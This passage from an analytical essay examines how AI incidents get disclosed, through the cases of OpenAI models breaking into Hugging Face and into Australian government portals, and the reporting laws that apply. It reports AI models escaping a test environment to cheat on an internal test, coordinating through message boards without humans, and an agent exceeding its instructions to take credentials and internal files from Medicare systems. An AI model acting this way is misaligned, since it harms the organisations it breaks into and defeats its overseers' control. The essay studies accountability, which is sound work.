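| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
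| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | New York State | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |

Materiality depends on what matters to investors, so the SEC rule protects shareholders rather than whoever suffered the intrusion. Data-breach laws come closer to protecting outsiders. If thieves copied the scoring firm's records, the firm would normally have to tell the loan applicant. But these laws work only if the organisation that held the data knows about the breach, and when a developer's agent gets into somebody else's system, the developer may be the only one who knows.

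Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's booking system during a test, reads some internal files and leaves. It doesn't touch patients' data or hurt anyone, and the cost is too small to matter to investors. The developer would probably not have to tell anyone under any of the four rules. Even if one of them applied, it would not require the developer to tell the hospital, which is the only party that can repair the booking system.

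Merken and Scarcella describe a similar gap for alarming behaviour that companies find in their own tests. A bill in Congress would require companies to report such behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm.

### Hugging Face and the limits of California's law

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test. OpenAI staff later revealed that the models had worked together through message boards, without human involvement.

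OpenAI announced the hack within weeks, but SB 53 apparently did not require it to report anything. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident fell short of the law's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has the same high threshold as in the Illinois act.

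The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Two models that broke out of a test to cheat on it seem fairly close to this. But under this wording, a company could easily conclude that it has nothing to report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

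OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026, a month after it announced the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter security requirements. One technology executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might struggle with the cost, which OpenAI itself calls high, so the proposal could also protect OpenAI's lead.

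The proposal is still good. A company that has to report only what it discovers has a reason not to look hard, and a duty to monitor would remove that excuse. But as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, the request was about monitoring and security, and would not by itself give the affected organisation a right to be told about an intrusion.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames the hack on the company's lack of safeguards. The suit does not rely on SB 53, so a company may face penalties for an incident that it never had to report under that law. But a prosecutor can sue over an incident only after learning about it. The Hugging Face intrusion was already widely known, but Bonta might never have heard about a less publicized one.

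Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had this problem. According to Merken and Scarcella, it reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

### A search for the price of skin medicines

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. The agency that runs it, Services Australia, had a website where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The company did not intend to release this model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products.

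*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. According to that account, the model had difficulty finding the figures and took actions nobody had authorised. It gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare service, retrieved internal files, credentials and statistics, and left files of its own behind. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

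People disagree about whether this was a hack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays an analysis by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, which found that the portal accepted queries from guests who had not logged in. The site may therefore have allowed part of what the agent did. But The Record wrote before OpenAI admitted that the model had also retrieved credentials, which is harder to explain innocently. Whether it was a hack could matter a great deal in a criminal case, but it matters less to whether OpenAI should have notified Services Australia. OpenAI knew that its model had gone beyond its instructions, and the agency would have wanted to know about the weakness either way.

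In November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show who knew what. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence in Australian time. That sequence and the date of the prime minister's announcement divide the 97 days between the intrusion and the public learning of it into four periods.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew? |
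|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, Services Australia once its staff had read the email and, from 15 September, the national cyber security agency |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | Senior government offices as well |

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so the company may have known slightly earlier. It found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face hack had prompted it to review what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Nine days later the news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, after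 a phone call with Sam Altman.

### What OpenAI got wrong

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to the organisations affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). This reason has some merit. A company that sends out alarms about every odd entry in its records will waste a lot of other people's time, and OpenAI had an enormous number of records to go through.

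But the extra weeks did not produce an accurate notice. In its September email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its public apology 18 days later, the company said that the model had retrieved some. This error was serious because a security team that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to change them. If the company was going to need corrections anyway, it could have sent a tentative warning in August and corrected that. Services Australia could have closed the portal after receiving a single sentence that named it.

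Kwon accepted this at the hearing, saying it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Dave Orr, head of safeguards at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said his company had looked for similar incidents involving Australian government systems and found none. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Orr said Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". This suggests that Anthropic did not regard four weeks as normal, though such a claim is easy to make about another company's incident.

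OpenAI also chose a strange way to report the incident, by emailing a public address better suited to a stranger who has noticed a flaw in a website. The email described a "security vulnerability", but Services Australia most needed to know that an outsider's software had already used it. The company had better contacts. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the incident. Altman may not have known about it, which would be a different failure.

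Other sites besides the Medicare one were involved. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the dates on which OpenAI notified each agency.

| Agency | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|
| Services Australia | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | 18 September |
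| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 24 September |

The last agency to be told heard on the day the prime minister went public. OpenAI said the incident fell below its threshold for disclosure because the agents had retrieved only material that seemed to be open to everyone. But the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, and the institute would have reason to want to know who had tried, even if nothing was taken. Bot Mutiny points out that, apart from this one explanation, OpenAI's apology does not say what its thresholds are. The institute could not have challenged the decision not to disclose, because it did not know about the incident and had never seen the rule.

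The company deserves some credit for looking for incidents, telling the agency about this one unprompted, and offering to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might otherwise never have discovered the breach. If a government punishes companies for what they report but never catches those that stay silent, it will receive fewer reports.

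### What went wrong inside government

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and its staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They began checking the reported vulnerability on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. According to the Guardian's dates, which Bot Mutiny relays, Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, that day. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the company had offered a briefing.

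It was reasonable for the agency to check the tip before alarming the whole government, since a public inbox probably receives many worthless messages. But its checks tested only whether a stranger could get in. The email had already said that one of OpenAI's models had done so. While its staff tested the weakness, the agency could have asked OpenAI what else the model had done. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on Tuesday, 22 September.

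Ministers complained loudly about the company, mostly with good reason. OpenAI held back the information for about three times as long as the nine days Services Australia took to get it to the prime minister's office. But nine days is still a long time. If the agent had been stealing patients' records or had still been inside the system, the people responsible for coordinating a national response would have lost more than a week.

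The government then kept the news from the public for another five days. It may have had a good reason, because announcing a weakness before it is fixed invites other people to exploit it. In the tabled messages, however, staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to, which suggests a less admirable reason as well. Andrew Hastie, an opposition politician, accused the government of a lack of transparency over the hack, according to 2GB's *'Why now?'* (2026). The messages became public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

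The prime minister's department has since reviewed the affair. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* treats companies' reporting obligations separately from how agencies share information and pass incidents upwards. This is right, because a law requiring OpenAI to write on 13 August would have saved four weeks, but it would not have made the agency read its warnings more than once a day or ring the sender.

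### Who was owed a notice, and how soon?

People who disagree about accountability would have sent the news to different addresses.

| To whom are organisations accountable? | Who should have heard from OpenAI? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Those who gave them their power | Its directors, the foundation that appoints them, and investors if the incident was material | As soon as staff understood that it was serious |
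| The people they affect | Services Australia, and patients if the agent had reached their records | At once |
| The public | Australians in general | Once Services Australia had made the portal safe |
| Expert authorities | Australia's cyber security and AI safety bodies, and a regulator in the United States | Within days, in confidence |
| Each audience in its own way | All of these, in separate messages | When each could use the information |

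Delegation is the weakest ground for saying that Australia had to be told. OpenAI's foundation may well have needed to know that the company's agents were straying into government systems, since its safety committee can demand changes. But neither Services Australia nor any Australian patient had delegated anything to OpenAI. They also could not have counted on hearing the news from investors. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, and even a shareholder in a listed company might reasonably have ignored some statistics about skin cream, though more than a hundred such incidents would be harder to dismiss.

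By contrast, delegation fits the relationships inside the Australian government very well. Services Australia answers to a minister, the minister answers to parliament, and a senator used that chain to get the messages published.

The case for telling Services Australia immediately is mainly practical, because it ran the portal and could close it, and telling it privately carried almost no risk. The case for telling patients is less clear. According to OpenAI, the agent did not reach their records. If so, they had no exposed data to protect and could have done nothing useful with a personal letter. But the agency held their information, and they would have had a claim to be told quickly if OpenAI's account had turned out to be wrong.

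Australians as a whole had a different interest. Medicare belongs to them, they elect the people who are supposed to protect it, and they have to decide how much they want their government to depend on companies like OpenAI. This gives them a claim to know even though nobody's records leaked, but not a claim to know first. A few days' silence while the agency repaired its system would have harmed nobody, provided the agency really was repairing it.

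OpenAI told the Australian committee that it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, each about its own case. Unlike the agency or the public, an expert regulator that received every notice could have seen whether the same model kept causing trouble, whether incidents were becoming more frequent, and whether the company's fixes worked. That regulator would naturally be in the United States, OpenAI's home country, where officials have the most power over the company. But an American regulator has no particular duty to Australians, so telling it could not replace telling Australia.

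The American deadlines give a rough idea of what "soon" might mean, although none of them applied here and New York's was not yet in force. If the clock had started on 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, the SEC's four business days on 18 August (assuming that the company judged the incident material straight away), and California's 15 days on 27 August. OpenAI missed the last of these dates by two weeks. The deadlines show that legislators think a company can work out that something has gone wrong in less than a month.

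OpenAI disclosed the incident, but nobody read its email for a day and a half, and another eleven days passed before anyone asked the company a question. These delays give some support to scepticism about transparency, and they matter for how the rule is written. OpenAI's email could satisfy a duty to "notify the government", but not a duty to reach a named office that is staffed around the clock and get a reply from it.

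### Who could ask questions, and who could punish?

The parliamentary committee was very good at one half of accountability, getting the company to account for its conduct. Within two weeks of the public announcement, Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, appeared before the committee, and its chair, Jo Briskey, told him that the incident was "utterly unacceptable". He apologised, explained the delay and conceded that the company's response was not good enough. He promised that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately and keep them informed, and said it was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. Most of the stages of giving an account, as Bovens defines it, took place that day.

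The committee's power over the company was much more limited. Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon instead. The committee could embarrass OpenAI and recommend new laws, but it could not fine the company, and promises made at a hearing are not legally binding. OpenAI still had something to lose, because it and its competitors want to build data centres and research labs in Australia and need the public to tolerate them. Pearlman thinks the company also missed a chance to win people over when Altman did not appear.

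Punishment was up to others, and it was unclear whether they could impose any. Albanese said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. According to the Guardian, the company had faced no sanction as of 24 September, and in October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. One difficulty is that crimes of unauthorised access usually depend on what somebody intended or knew. Marles himself said of the agent that "it was unintended. It wasn't asked to." Prosecutors might have to show that people at the company were reckless in letting the agent run.

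Late notice is far easier to prove, because investigators need the dates when the company recorded the incident and when it told the agency, and in this case both are known. But Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for AI-related cyber incidents, so OpenAI had no deadline to meet. The government is considering such a regime and plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting.

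California had the opposite problem. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, can take OpenAI to court and seek penalties over the Hugging Face incident, but he acts for Californians. An Australian patient has no more say over his priorities than the loan applicant has over a regulator's. If each government can act only on the incidents it hears about, a developer's home state may be the last to learn of harm abroad.

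OpenAI has offered to help design the new rules. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company intends to work with the country on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. The company is setting up a taskforce of outside Australian experts to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year. OpenAI probably knows more about these incidents than anyone else, so it would be unreasonable to refuse its help. But OpenAI should not get to choose the next disclosure threshold, because it has just applied one that nobody else had seen.

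Notification rules will also have to specify what comes with the notice. Bot Mutiny reports that neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's activity logs, and that no independent party has confirmed that patients' records were untouched. The correction about credentials is a good reason not to rely on the company's word alone. A reporting law could require a developer to give the affected agency the relevant logs with its first warning, even if that warning is only two lines long.
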